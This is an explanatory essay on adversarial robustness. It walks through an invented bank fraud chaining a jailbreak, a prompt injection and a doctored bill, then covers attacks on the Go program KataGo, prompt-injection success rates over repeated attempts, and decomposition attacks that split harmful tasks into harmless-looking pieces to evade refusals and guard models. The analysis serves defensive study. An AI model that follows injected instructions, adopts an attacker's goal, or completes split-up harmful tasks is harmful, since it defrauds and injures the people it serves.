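# When a human attacker supplies the plan and an AI model supplies the errors: misuse, alignment failure and the priority of robustness

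## Background: crafted inputs, isolated failures and attackers with a plan

People can deliberately cause AI models to make mistakes. A slightly altered picture can make an image classifier choose the wrong label, and an oddly worded request can make a chatbot give an answer that its developer trained it to withhold. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these attacks. An attacker with a goal can also plan a sequence of the model's mistakes, using each one to set up the next.

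In an invented example, a bank runs an AI assistant that answers questions in a public chat window, files incoming letters and updates customers' records. A fraudster who wants one customer's savings first causes three errors, none of which moves any money by itself. In the chat window, he rephrases his question until the assistant explains something its developer trained it to withhold: a payment to a company already on a customer's list of payees needs only a code, which the bank texts to the customer's phone. Some days later he posts a letter in the customer's name that includes an order to replace the phone number on file, printed too faintly for a clerk to notice. The assistant files the letter and replaces the number. A wrong phone number is a nuisance that banks correct every day. He then sends in an electricity bill with a doctored image, and the assistant mistakes his account for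 the electricity company's and updates the customer's list of payees.

Finally, he calls the bank in her name and asks for a transfer to the electricity company. The payment system works as designed. It finds the payee on the list and sends a code to the phone on file. The fraudster reads the code back, and the transfer empties the account.

### The basic terms

The chat messages, the letter and the bill are all adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that somebody makes or chooses in order to make a model fail. The idea comes from work on images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) sets it out mathematically, using a natural input x, such as a photograph of a panda, and a copy x̃ for which the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is very small. If the network gives the right answer for x and a wrong one for x̃, x̃ is an adversarial example. The doctored bill is of this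 type. Attacks on language models seldom depend on invisible changes. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), they work mainly through the meaning, grammar and context of a text.

Each of the assistant's three errors was an isolated failure, meaning a wrong or harmful output tied to one input, with no aim of the model's own that carries over to the next step. Only the fraudster, who had a plan, connected the chat to the letter and the letter to the bill. Planning here includes choosing a goal, dividing it into steps, ordering them, recovering from setbacks and checking that the goal is met. His work, which took perhaps three weeks, was a campaign, which is a series of steps over time that serve one goal, whoever holds the goal.

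What he did in the chat window was a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The letter was a prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone hides in material a model reads (a web page, an email, a file) and that the model then follows against its user's interest. Unlike a jailbreaker, the author of a prompt injection doesn't have to use the application. Researchers use these terms more loosely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions, says that a jailbreak can count as one, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for cases like the letter.

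If the assistant could only talk, the fraudster would have learned only a rule about payments. But it could also edit records, which makes it an agent: a model that acts through tools over many steps rather than only answering in text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, adds in its glossary that an agent pursues goals with "little to no human oversight". At the bank, this means that an error by the assistant changes a record before any clerk has looked at it.

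Robustness is the degree to which a model behaves as intended even on adversarial inputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the word in much the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Bengio and colleagues use it more broadly to mean safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attack.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or acts on dispositions that its developer or operator did not intend. An alignment failure is a harm traceable to misalignment.

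### Why crafted inputs work

A model learns its rules through training, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it answers most of a large set of examples correctly. Where examples are plentiful, they tightly constrain the learned rule. Elsewhere, the learned rule can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing, because nobody has tried those inputs. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network that has learned to sort cats from dogs and is then shown a fish. The fish is obviously a strange input for that network, but, as the brief explains, people cannot always guess which inputs will be strange to a model.

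A toy experiment shows that a network can pass a large random test even though the rule it has learned is wrong. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The correct rule uses only a point's distance from the centre. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million further ones. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and along most of its axes it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. So there were points the network would misclassify, but they were so rare that 10 million random draws missed them all. The random test therefore doesn't show how hard such points would be to find for someone who searched for them deliberately.

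Searching for adversarial inputs also takes little effort, at least for someone who has the model's parameters. Training computes how to adjust the parameters to reduce the model's error. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed and use the same computation to find changes to the input that increase the error. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Attackers without the parameters can query the model and observe its answers or, as NIST describes, build an adversarial example against a different model and use it on the target.

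Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that very small changes are enough because neural networks compute in a largely linear way. A linear rule multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a barely visible amount, each in the direction set by its weight, all the shifts push the total the same way, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers to shift. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), attributed the problem to the data instead. Images contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people overlook, and nothing in ordinary training favours the patterns people use. The paper's evidence is odd but rather strong. A network trained only on doctored images, whose labels looked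 wrong to a human, still classified ordinary images well. On either account, a model can do well on the inputs it usually receives and still fail on many that an attacker could find.

With language models, the gap between the learned rule and the intended one often concerns refusal. Developers use examples to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training works less well where examples are scarce. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that make up little of their training data.

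Prompt injection also works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to process in a single channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) explains that the model draws no inherent distinction between the two because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The faint line in the bank letter reached the assistant in the same form as the bank's own instructions. Databases had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited through SQL injection, and programmers learned to fix it by keeping commands and data strictly separate. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever manage this for language models. He advises assuming that the assistant can be confused and restricting what it can do.

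### An old weakness, and its present state

NIST traces attacks on trained classifiers back to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. The modern literature starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a change too small to see could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction, and gave adversarial examples their name. It also found that an image altered to fool one network tended to fool others, including networks trained on different data. Researchers later carried out attacks with physical objects, printing spectacle frames that misled facial recognition systems and putting black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them.

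In a talk from the time of GPT-4, Carlini illustrated the problem with a photograph that a network correctly labelled a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence and, after an invisible change, labelled guacamole with 99 per cent. By his count, researchers had written some nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years and had made very limited progress. He changed one character in the test code for a defence published at a leading security conference that year, and the classifier's accuracy dropped from 92 per cent to 5 per cent under attack. He allowed that text might be easier to defend than images, but he was more worried that nobody knew how to check whether a defence for a language model had worked.

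Robustness has since improved. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* recorded falling success rates for prompt injection, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that many leading models now resist most of the familiar jailbreaking methods. But they also judged modern systems "persistently vulnerable" and described a crowd-sourced exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. One reason is that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they are responding to attacks that somebody has already found. A fraudster may now have to work harder to get each error from a model, but these findings don't suggest that models have stopped making them.

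### Two questions

Harm like the bank customer's raises the questions of whether to classify it as misuse or as an alignment failure, and what the answer implies for how much work developers should put into robustness.

The usual definitions allow both labels. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, which the fraudster did. It defines misalignment as an AI's "propensity" to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. The assistant's conduct conflicted with the intentions of its developer, the bank and the customer, but it is far from obvious that three errors on three peculiar inputs amount to a propensity.

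The label matters partly because people disagree about how dangerous isolated failures are. Some argue that these failures are tolerable because nothing directs them, but an attacker can direct them.

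## Who supplies the plan: dividing a campaign between human and model

In the bank case, the fraudster did all of the planning. Other attackers might ask a model to suggest the steps, or give it the whole goal and leave it to work unsupervised. To say who supplies the plan in those cases, we have to divide planning into its parts.

Planning a campaign consists of five jobs, any of which a human or a model can do. Whoever does them with the campaign's goal in view supplies the plan. In the table below, the middle column shows the fraudster doing each job, and the right-hand column changes the story so that the assistant does it instead.

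| Planning job | The fraudster does it | The assistant does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | He picks a customer and decides to empty her account | It starts moving her money although nobody has asked it to |
| Dividing the goal into steps | He works out that he needs the payment rule, a new phone number and a false payee | Told only to get the money, it works out what stands in the way |
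| Ordering the steps | He changes the phone number before asking for the transfer, because the code goes to that phone | It finds the same dependency and schedules its actions to fit |
| Recovering from setbacks | A clerk restores the old number, and he posts another letter | It notices the old number in the record and changes it again |
| Judging success | He looks at the balance of his own account | It confirms that the transfer went through, and stops |

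In the pure case, the human does all five jobs. An attacker can also split them with a model. If the fraudster asked a chatbot to draft the scheme and then carried it out himself, the chatbot would do the dividing and the ordering, and he would do the rest.

The phrase "with the campaign's goal in view" matters because a model can plan several steps without planning the campaign. To file the forged letter, the assistant had to open it, find the right customer and change a field in her record. It planned those steps in order to file a letter, and the theft played no part in its planning.

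### Two tests

The records of a campaign don't always show who did which job, but two tests help. In the removal test, an analyst considers whether the harm would continue if the human disappeared after the first step. In the replacement test, the analyst considers whether, with a model that doesn't make the error, the campaign would stop or the attacker would find another way to continue.

If the police arrest the fraudster just after his chat session, the assistant has told him how payments work, but it moves on to the next customer's question, and nobody forges a letter or doctors a bill. If they arrest him a week later, the customer he targeted still has a wrong phone number on file, but nobody continues the fraud. Even after all three errors, her money stays where it is until somebody calls the bank and reads back a code.

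The replacement test gives a more mixed result, because the fraudster's campaign depended heavily on the error with the letter and hardly at all on the one in the chat window. If the assistant had refused to explain the payment rule in the chat, he could have learned it by opening his own account and paying a bill, which would have taken a few days. If the assistant had ignored the faint line in the letter, the code would have gone to the customer's real phone. The fraudster would then have had to persuade a clerk to change the number, and the clerk might have questioned him.

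The removal test shows who carries the plan forward, and the replacement test shows how much the plan needs the model's error. The removal test can miss planning done by a model. If a chatbot had drafted the scheme, arresting the fraudster would still have stopped everything. We therefore also have to look at where the plan came from.

### A Go program that loses to a trick

The writer of an invented case chooses its outcome, so a real case is more useful. The clearest one comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every free point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. One part of its neural network suggests moves and another estimates its chance of winning, and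 it searches through possible continuations before each move. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best humans.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to beat KataGo without playing better Go. They could query its network on any board position, but they did not use its parameters. They trained an adversary program by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary began with random play against an early, weak version and moved up to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

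A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary first learned to make KataGo, with its search switched off, pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computer programs use. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different attack. It lured KataGo into building a chain of stones that closed into a ring, surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. The new adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's.

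The adversary is bad at ordinary Go. It ended up with a novice's rank after over 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the server. He also won when he gave the bot a head start of three, five and nine stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically any human or machine opponent.

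A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how strange this is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap and had studied the program for months. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as calm and territorial. Before the match, he had said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Shin faced a later version of the program, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, Pelrine gave a nine-stone handicap while Shin received two stones, and it would be odd to attribute that difference to Pelrine being the better player.

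Pelrine did all five planning jobs. He chose to win by capturing one large ring. He set up a small group of stones as bait, let KataGo surround it, surrounded KataGo's stones in turn, and tried to make the capture certain before KataGo reacted. Meanwhile he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In the nine-stone game, the bait was harder to place because KataGo already had the area surrounded. His encirclement also had numerous defects, but KataGo used none of them to escape. When the adversary program plays in his place, another AI does much of this work, but KataGo still does none of it.

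Nobody ran the removal test itself on KataGo, but some of the games that the adversary lost come close to it. In four of the ten losses that the researchers examined, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but made a different move, and KataGo then saved its stones and won. The damage depended on an opponent who followed the plan to the end.

### A false estimate and a correct goal

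In a typical defeat, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often revised this only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo has irreversibly lost. In one game the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring at any point before the adversary's move 189, with moves that a human who had played for a few months might have found.

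KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge whether a group that loops back on itself is safe. Such groups are very rare in normal games, so they were also rare in KataGo's training. The researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, which broke the ring but had almost no effect on the real state of the game. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

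So KataGo was trying to win and had misread the board. More time to search should make a program better at pursuing whatever goal it has, and it brought KataGo closer to winning. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had thrown away a won game. At its original setting of about 1,600 positions per move, it chose wrongly in all ten, and at 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. That is what one would expect if its goal was to win, and it counts against the objection that KataGo's real goal is a high estimate because it only picks moves its own estimates favour. But in five positions from games against a better-trained adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

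*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR.AI, a research non-profit where several of the Go researchers worked, attributes the vulnerability of current systems largely to incompetence. It notes that even KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting. That explanation seems right for KataGo, but poor robustness can also produce a wrong goal. Developers often use one model to score another's work during training. If the scoring model makes errors, the model in training can learn to exploit them and may then "capably pursue the wrong objective", as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) puts it. KataGo's network, by contrast, learned to estimate its chances from the results of finished games, which have a definite winner.

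The same blind spot caused KataGo's errors on move after move within a game, but those errors had no common aim. The bank assistant's three errors had neither a common aim nor a common cause.

### Replacing KataGo

In Go, people have run the replacement test by training new versions of KataGo to resist the attack and then attacking those. From December 2022, Wu started a tiny share of KataGo's training games, about 0.08 per cent, from positions he had picked to teach it about rings. The original adversary won less often over the following months, and it won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 on a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing rings.

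In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether any straightforward defence would hold. They tried later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of Wu's positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual type of neural network. The table gives the win rates of new adversaries, each trained against the program it played.

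| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with Wu's positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program using a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries found a new variation on the ring. The one with the 91 per cent win rate instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a place where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. A human expert could reproduce several of the new attacks by hand.

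The defences did help. After nine rounds of training against attacks, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to those attacks. The adversary that beat it 81 per cent of the time at 512 positions per move won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute compared with mounting it, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so we can't tell from these figures how the 2026 program would do.

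The result of the replacement test therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who knows only the original trick loses to the retrained program and cannot beat it at ordinary Go, so even a narrow fix ends their campaign. A team that can train new adversaries finds another trick that works, and can then teach it to a human player. In both cases, any recovery from the setback has to come from the attacker.

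### One failure followed by competent work

Suppose now that the bank has a much more capable assistant, and that the fraudster needs only one adversarial input, a jailbreak that gets the assistant to adopt emptying the customer's account as its task. The fraudster chooses the goal, and the assistant does the other four jobs. It works out what it needs, changes the phone number and adds a payee. When a clerk restores the old number, it finds another way, and it then checks that the money has arrived.

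In this campaign, the model fails once, at the start, and then does the rest of the work competently. In the pure case, the attacker needs a new failure each time he wants something harmful from the model, and between failures the model goes on working for the bank. The removal test separates the two cases because here the theft continues without the fraudster. A model that resisted his one input would stop him, at least until he found another input or another model.

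In the later steps of this campaign, an aim carries over from each step to the next, so the failures are not isolated. The aim came from outside, so it is debatable whether it is the model's own, but it organises the model's behaviour much as an aim of its own would.

The two cases also differ in what the attacker gains from a capable model. KataGo's strength at Go was of little use to Pelrine, who mostly needed it to respond predictably to his bait. The fraudster on holiday can use the assistant's full ability. In his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) asked whether the first models able to cause serious large-scale harm would still be "stupid enough" to fall for relatively simple jailbreaks, and thought the answer far from obvious. He also said that bigger models are harder but more valuable to exploit. This applies most when one exploit gives the attacker everything the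 model can do.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* claims that an aligned but exploitable system "would not necessarily pose a danger". This is easy to accept for a program that can only be tricked into losing at Go, but harder to accept for an agent that adopts an attacker's goal and pursues it well, because while it does so it no longer acts on the aims that made it aligned.

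Many attackers would probably settle for something in between, letting the model work out the steps and checking on it every evening. The removal test then measures how far the campaign gets before it needs the human again.

### Two campaigns with the same record

Two games of Go could have the same record, move for move. In the first, Pelrine plays KataGo, captures a ring of its stones and wins. In the second, the program in KataGo's place understands rings but intends to lose, and its opponent is a mediocre player with no plan. The program builds a ring where his natural moves will surround it, leaves the ring undefended and resigns when he captures it. Pelrine planned the defeat in the first game, and the program planned it in the second. Since the records are identical, one might think the games differ only in their history.

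KataGo and a program that intends to lose behave differently when conditions change. If the opponent doesn't complete the capture, KataGo saves its stones and wins, as it did in those four games against the adversary, while the other program has to find another way to lose. With more time to search, KataGo tends to avoid the trap, but the other program loses more convincingly. If Pelrine leaves the server, KataGo goes back to beating everyone who doesn't know the trick, whereas the other program keeps losing to whoever it plays next.

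A program that misperceives rings should also differ internally from one that loses deliberately. The deliberate loser would need an internal state that kept track of losing and connected one move to the next. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on positions with a closed ring and on nearly identical positions without one. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. The researchers caution that the root cause may lie elsewhere in the network, but this is the kind of result one would expect from a misperception of rings.

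Investigators at a bank with suspicious records could apply the same reasoning. They could restore the customer's old phone number and watch who reacts, or run a copy of the assistant on slightly altered letters. An isolated failure should disappear once the letter no longer contains the trick, whereas an assistant with an aim should look for another way to carry out the theft. The test is less reliable here than with KataGo, because an assistant capable of planning the theft might also recognise a replay and behave well until it ended.

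## How an attacker joins separate failures into one campaign

The fraudster needed the bank's assistant to make an error at each of three steps, and his plan could have failed at any of them. Attackers have three main ways to get through such a series, and they can combine all three in a single campaign. They can repeat a step until it works, split the task into requests that a model has little reason to refuse, or mislead the model into an action that makes the next step possible.

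### Repeating a step until it works

Suppose a single attempt at a step works with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A campaign needs every step to work, so we multiply these probabilities together. If step i works with probability pᵢ per attempt and allows kᵢ attempts, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

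∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^kᵢ]

where ∏ stands for the product over all the steps. The table works this out for a campaign of four steps in which every attempt has a 20 per cent chance.

| Attempts allowed per step | A given step succeeds | All four steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 49% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% |

The model is equally easy to fool in every row. With one attempt per step, the attacker succeeds in one campaign out of 625. With ten attempts per step, he succeeds more often than not.

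The fraudster gains this much because he keeps each success. Once the assistant has changed the phone number, he can fail nine times with the electricity bill without forging the letter again. If every failure sent him back to the start, he would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of success in ten full runs through the four steps. Tracking what has worked and retrying the rest is part of planning, which he does without the assistant's help.

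The number of attempts the fraudster can make depends on the step. In a chat window, he can rephrase a question a hundred times in an evening. A forged letter takes days, and a clerk may get suspicious if a customer changes her phone number every week. If one step allows only one attempt, with a 20 per cent chance of success, the whole campaign has at most a 20 per cent chance, however often he repeats the other steps. But a fraudster who doesn't care whose savings he takes can repeat the whole campaign against other customers. Even with a 0.16 per cent chance of success each time, he would have about an 80 per cent chance of robbing at least one person if he tried a thousand customers.

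### When failures are correlated

The formula assumes that attempts at the same step are independent of each other and that the steps are independent too. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

A success rate of 20 per cent at one step might mean that the trick always works on the assistant at one bank in five and never at the others. Ten attempts at that step are then no better than one, and the chance of completing four such steps stays at 0.16 per cent however long the attacker keeps trying. More generally, if the chance of success varies between targets around an average of p, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts from p, because the failures are concentrated on the hard targets. Learning from failures, as the Go adversary did, has the opposite effect, because the attacker's later attempts are better than his earlier ones.

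Correlation between steps usually helps the attacker. If the same trick works either at all four steps or at none, a campaign with one attempt per step succeeds 20 per cent of the time instead of 0.16 per cent. Such correlation is more likely if the bank uses one model for everything. Using several models may not fully solve the problem, given the old finding that an image altered to fool one network tends to fool others. But success at one step can also make the next one harder. If the bank notifies the customer about her new phone number, she may call to complain, and the fraudster's chances then fall below the product of the separate success rates.

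In the extreme cases above, the formula's estimate is too high or too low by a factor of more than a hundred. The formula helps explain why repetition matters, but a forecast for a real system needs measurements.

### Prompt injection rates by number of attempts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of these measurements in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The table below takes the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from VentureBeat. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a passage quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026). The last column applies the formula for a single step to the one-attempt rate.

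| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface and extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
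| Opus 5, the same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent. The gap is small for Opus 5, where rounding could account for most of it, but large for Opus 4.5. More than a third of the attacks on Opus 4.5 had not succeeded after a hundred attempts, so some combinations of attack and target must resist almost any amount of repetition. Still, persistence helped attackers a great deal, and a reader who saw only the 4.7 per cent figure would badly underestimate the risk.

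The rates also depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.6 let through 17.8 per cent of single attempts in the graphical setting, but none of 200 in a constrained coding environment. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the rate in the graphical setting after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. VentureBeat gives a second coding result for Opus 4.8, against an attacker that used a Gray Swan tool to adapt its approach. This attacker got through on 7.03 per cent of single attempts, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards, compared with 0.5 per cent for the same model on the benchmark. OpenAI's results vary similarly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

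Developers also measure attack success in different ways. On a page about its browser extension, Anthropic reports that 1.4 per cent of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. If attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would get through at least once in 100 attempts about 76 per cent of the time. The true chance is probably lower because failures are correlated, but it could still be many times 1.4 per cent.

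The best recent models resist prompt injection well. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat Muse Spark, the strongest model not made by Anthropic, within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But it also reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, so resistance to injected instructions doesn't guarantee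 resistance to a malicious user. Anthropic announced newer models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

If the four steps were independent, injections at Opus 5's 15-attempt rate of 2.0 per cent would succeed at all four about once in six million campaigns. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20.0 per cent, they would do so once in 625. If one trick worked on all four steps, the chances would be 2 and 20 per cent respectively. A chain of robust steps therefore protects much less if an attacker can find such a trick, and a benchmark of known attacks can't show whether one exists.

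### Splitting a task into harmless requests

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Unlike the attacks described so far, which need the model to go wrong, this one relies on the model answering well.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an attacker who has several models to choose from. At each turn, he looks at all the outputs so far, picks a model and writes a prompt for it. He succeeds if one of the outputs meets a fixed condition, such as being working malicious code. The researchers assumed that he could not produce this output himself, since otherwise he would not need the models.

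The attack works because many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, can do the difficult part but refuses anything openly malicious. A weaker open model seldom refuses but can't do the difficult part. The attacker gives the difficult part to the frontier model and the harmful part to the weaker one, so he never has to get around the frontier model's refusal training.

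In manual decomposition, a human decides how to split the task between the models. Jones and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security hole. The frontier model wrote a sound program, and the weak model added the hole. In the second, the attacker wanted realistic nude images of people in specified scenes. The frontier model drew the scene with the people clothed, and the weak model edited the picture.

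For tasks that are hard for a human to split, the researchers used automated decomposition. The weak model reads the malicious task and proposes three related but harmless tasks. The frontier model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the original task. The researchers tested this on Python scripts for hacking and on tweets meant to lower particular users' opinion of a politician.

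The table shows the main results. For each model working alone, it gives the better of two scores, one from a single request and one from splitting the task and doing every part itself.

| Task | Weak model alone | Frontier model alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a security hole | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a security hole | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 49.7% |
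| Code with a security hole | Mixtral 8x7B: 25.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 31.3% |
| Nude images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 4% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 14% |
| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |
| Nude images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 12% | DALL-E 3: 1% | 54% |
| Malicious Python scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |

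For the tweets, the attacker combined Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus. The combination did better than either model alone in every setting, and the improvement grew from 5 per cent when the tweets had to work on one user to 33 per cent when they had to work on two at once. But GPT-4 simulated the users, predicting their reactions from old tweets by accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so this result is weak evidence about real persuasion.

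The code and script results are more solid, though GPT-4 also judged those, and a language model wrote the tasks. In the single-model control, Llama 2 70B gained almost nothing from splitting a task and working through the parts by itself, so most of the gain came from adding the frontier model.

How much the frontier model adds depends on the weak model it is paired with. Under the replacement test from the Go case, if Claude refused to write even the harmless program, an attacker using Llama 2 70B would lose nearly all his success rate, one using Mistral 7B would keep about half, and one using Mixtral would lose very little. Jones and colleagues expect this type of misuse to get worse as both weak and frontier models improve, and most of their combinations did better with a stronger frontier model. But a rising success rate for the combination doesn't by itself mean that the frontier model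 is responsible for more of the harm. The researchers also did not try exhaustively to jailbreak the frontier models, and they allow that a good jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some tasks.

In manual decomposition, the human does all the planning. In automated decomposition, the weak model is given the malicious goal and helps divide the task, while the frontier model is never given that goal.

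### Decomposition attacks on current agents

The models in the 2024 experiments are now very old. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories and file storage. The tasks included data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each agent received each task first as a single request and then in pieces, six on average. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between pieces, as though each piece came from a different account. Intruders in a 2025 espionage campaign had already split up their work in a similar way.

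| | Tasks refused, whole | Tasks refused, split | Tasks completed, whole | Tasks completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The 2024 attacker needed a second model for the harmful part. Here a single agent carried out all the pieces, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing only the task and a description of the workplace. The attacker still needed a capable agent. A small Llama model without refusal training accepted all 253 whole tasks but completed none.

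The researchers also showed each piece on its own to three guard models, which classify requests as harmful or harmless. On average, the guard models passed between 96.5 and 97.3 per cent of the pieces. Splitting a task into more pieces also gives the defender more chances to detect it. If each of six pieces has a 3 per cent chance of looking harmful, about 17 per cent of tasks contain at least one that does, which is close to the highest refusal rate the agents reached on split tasks.

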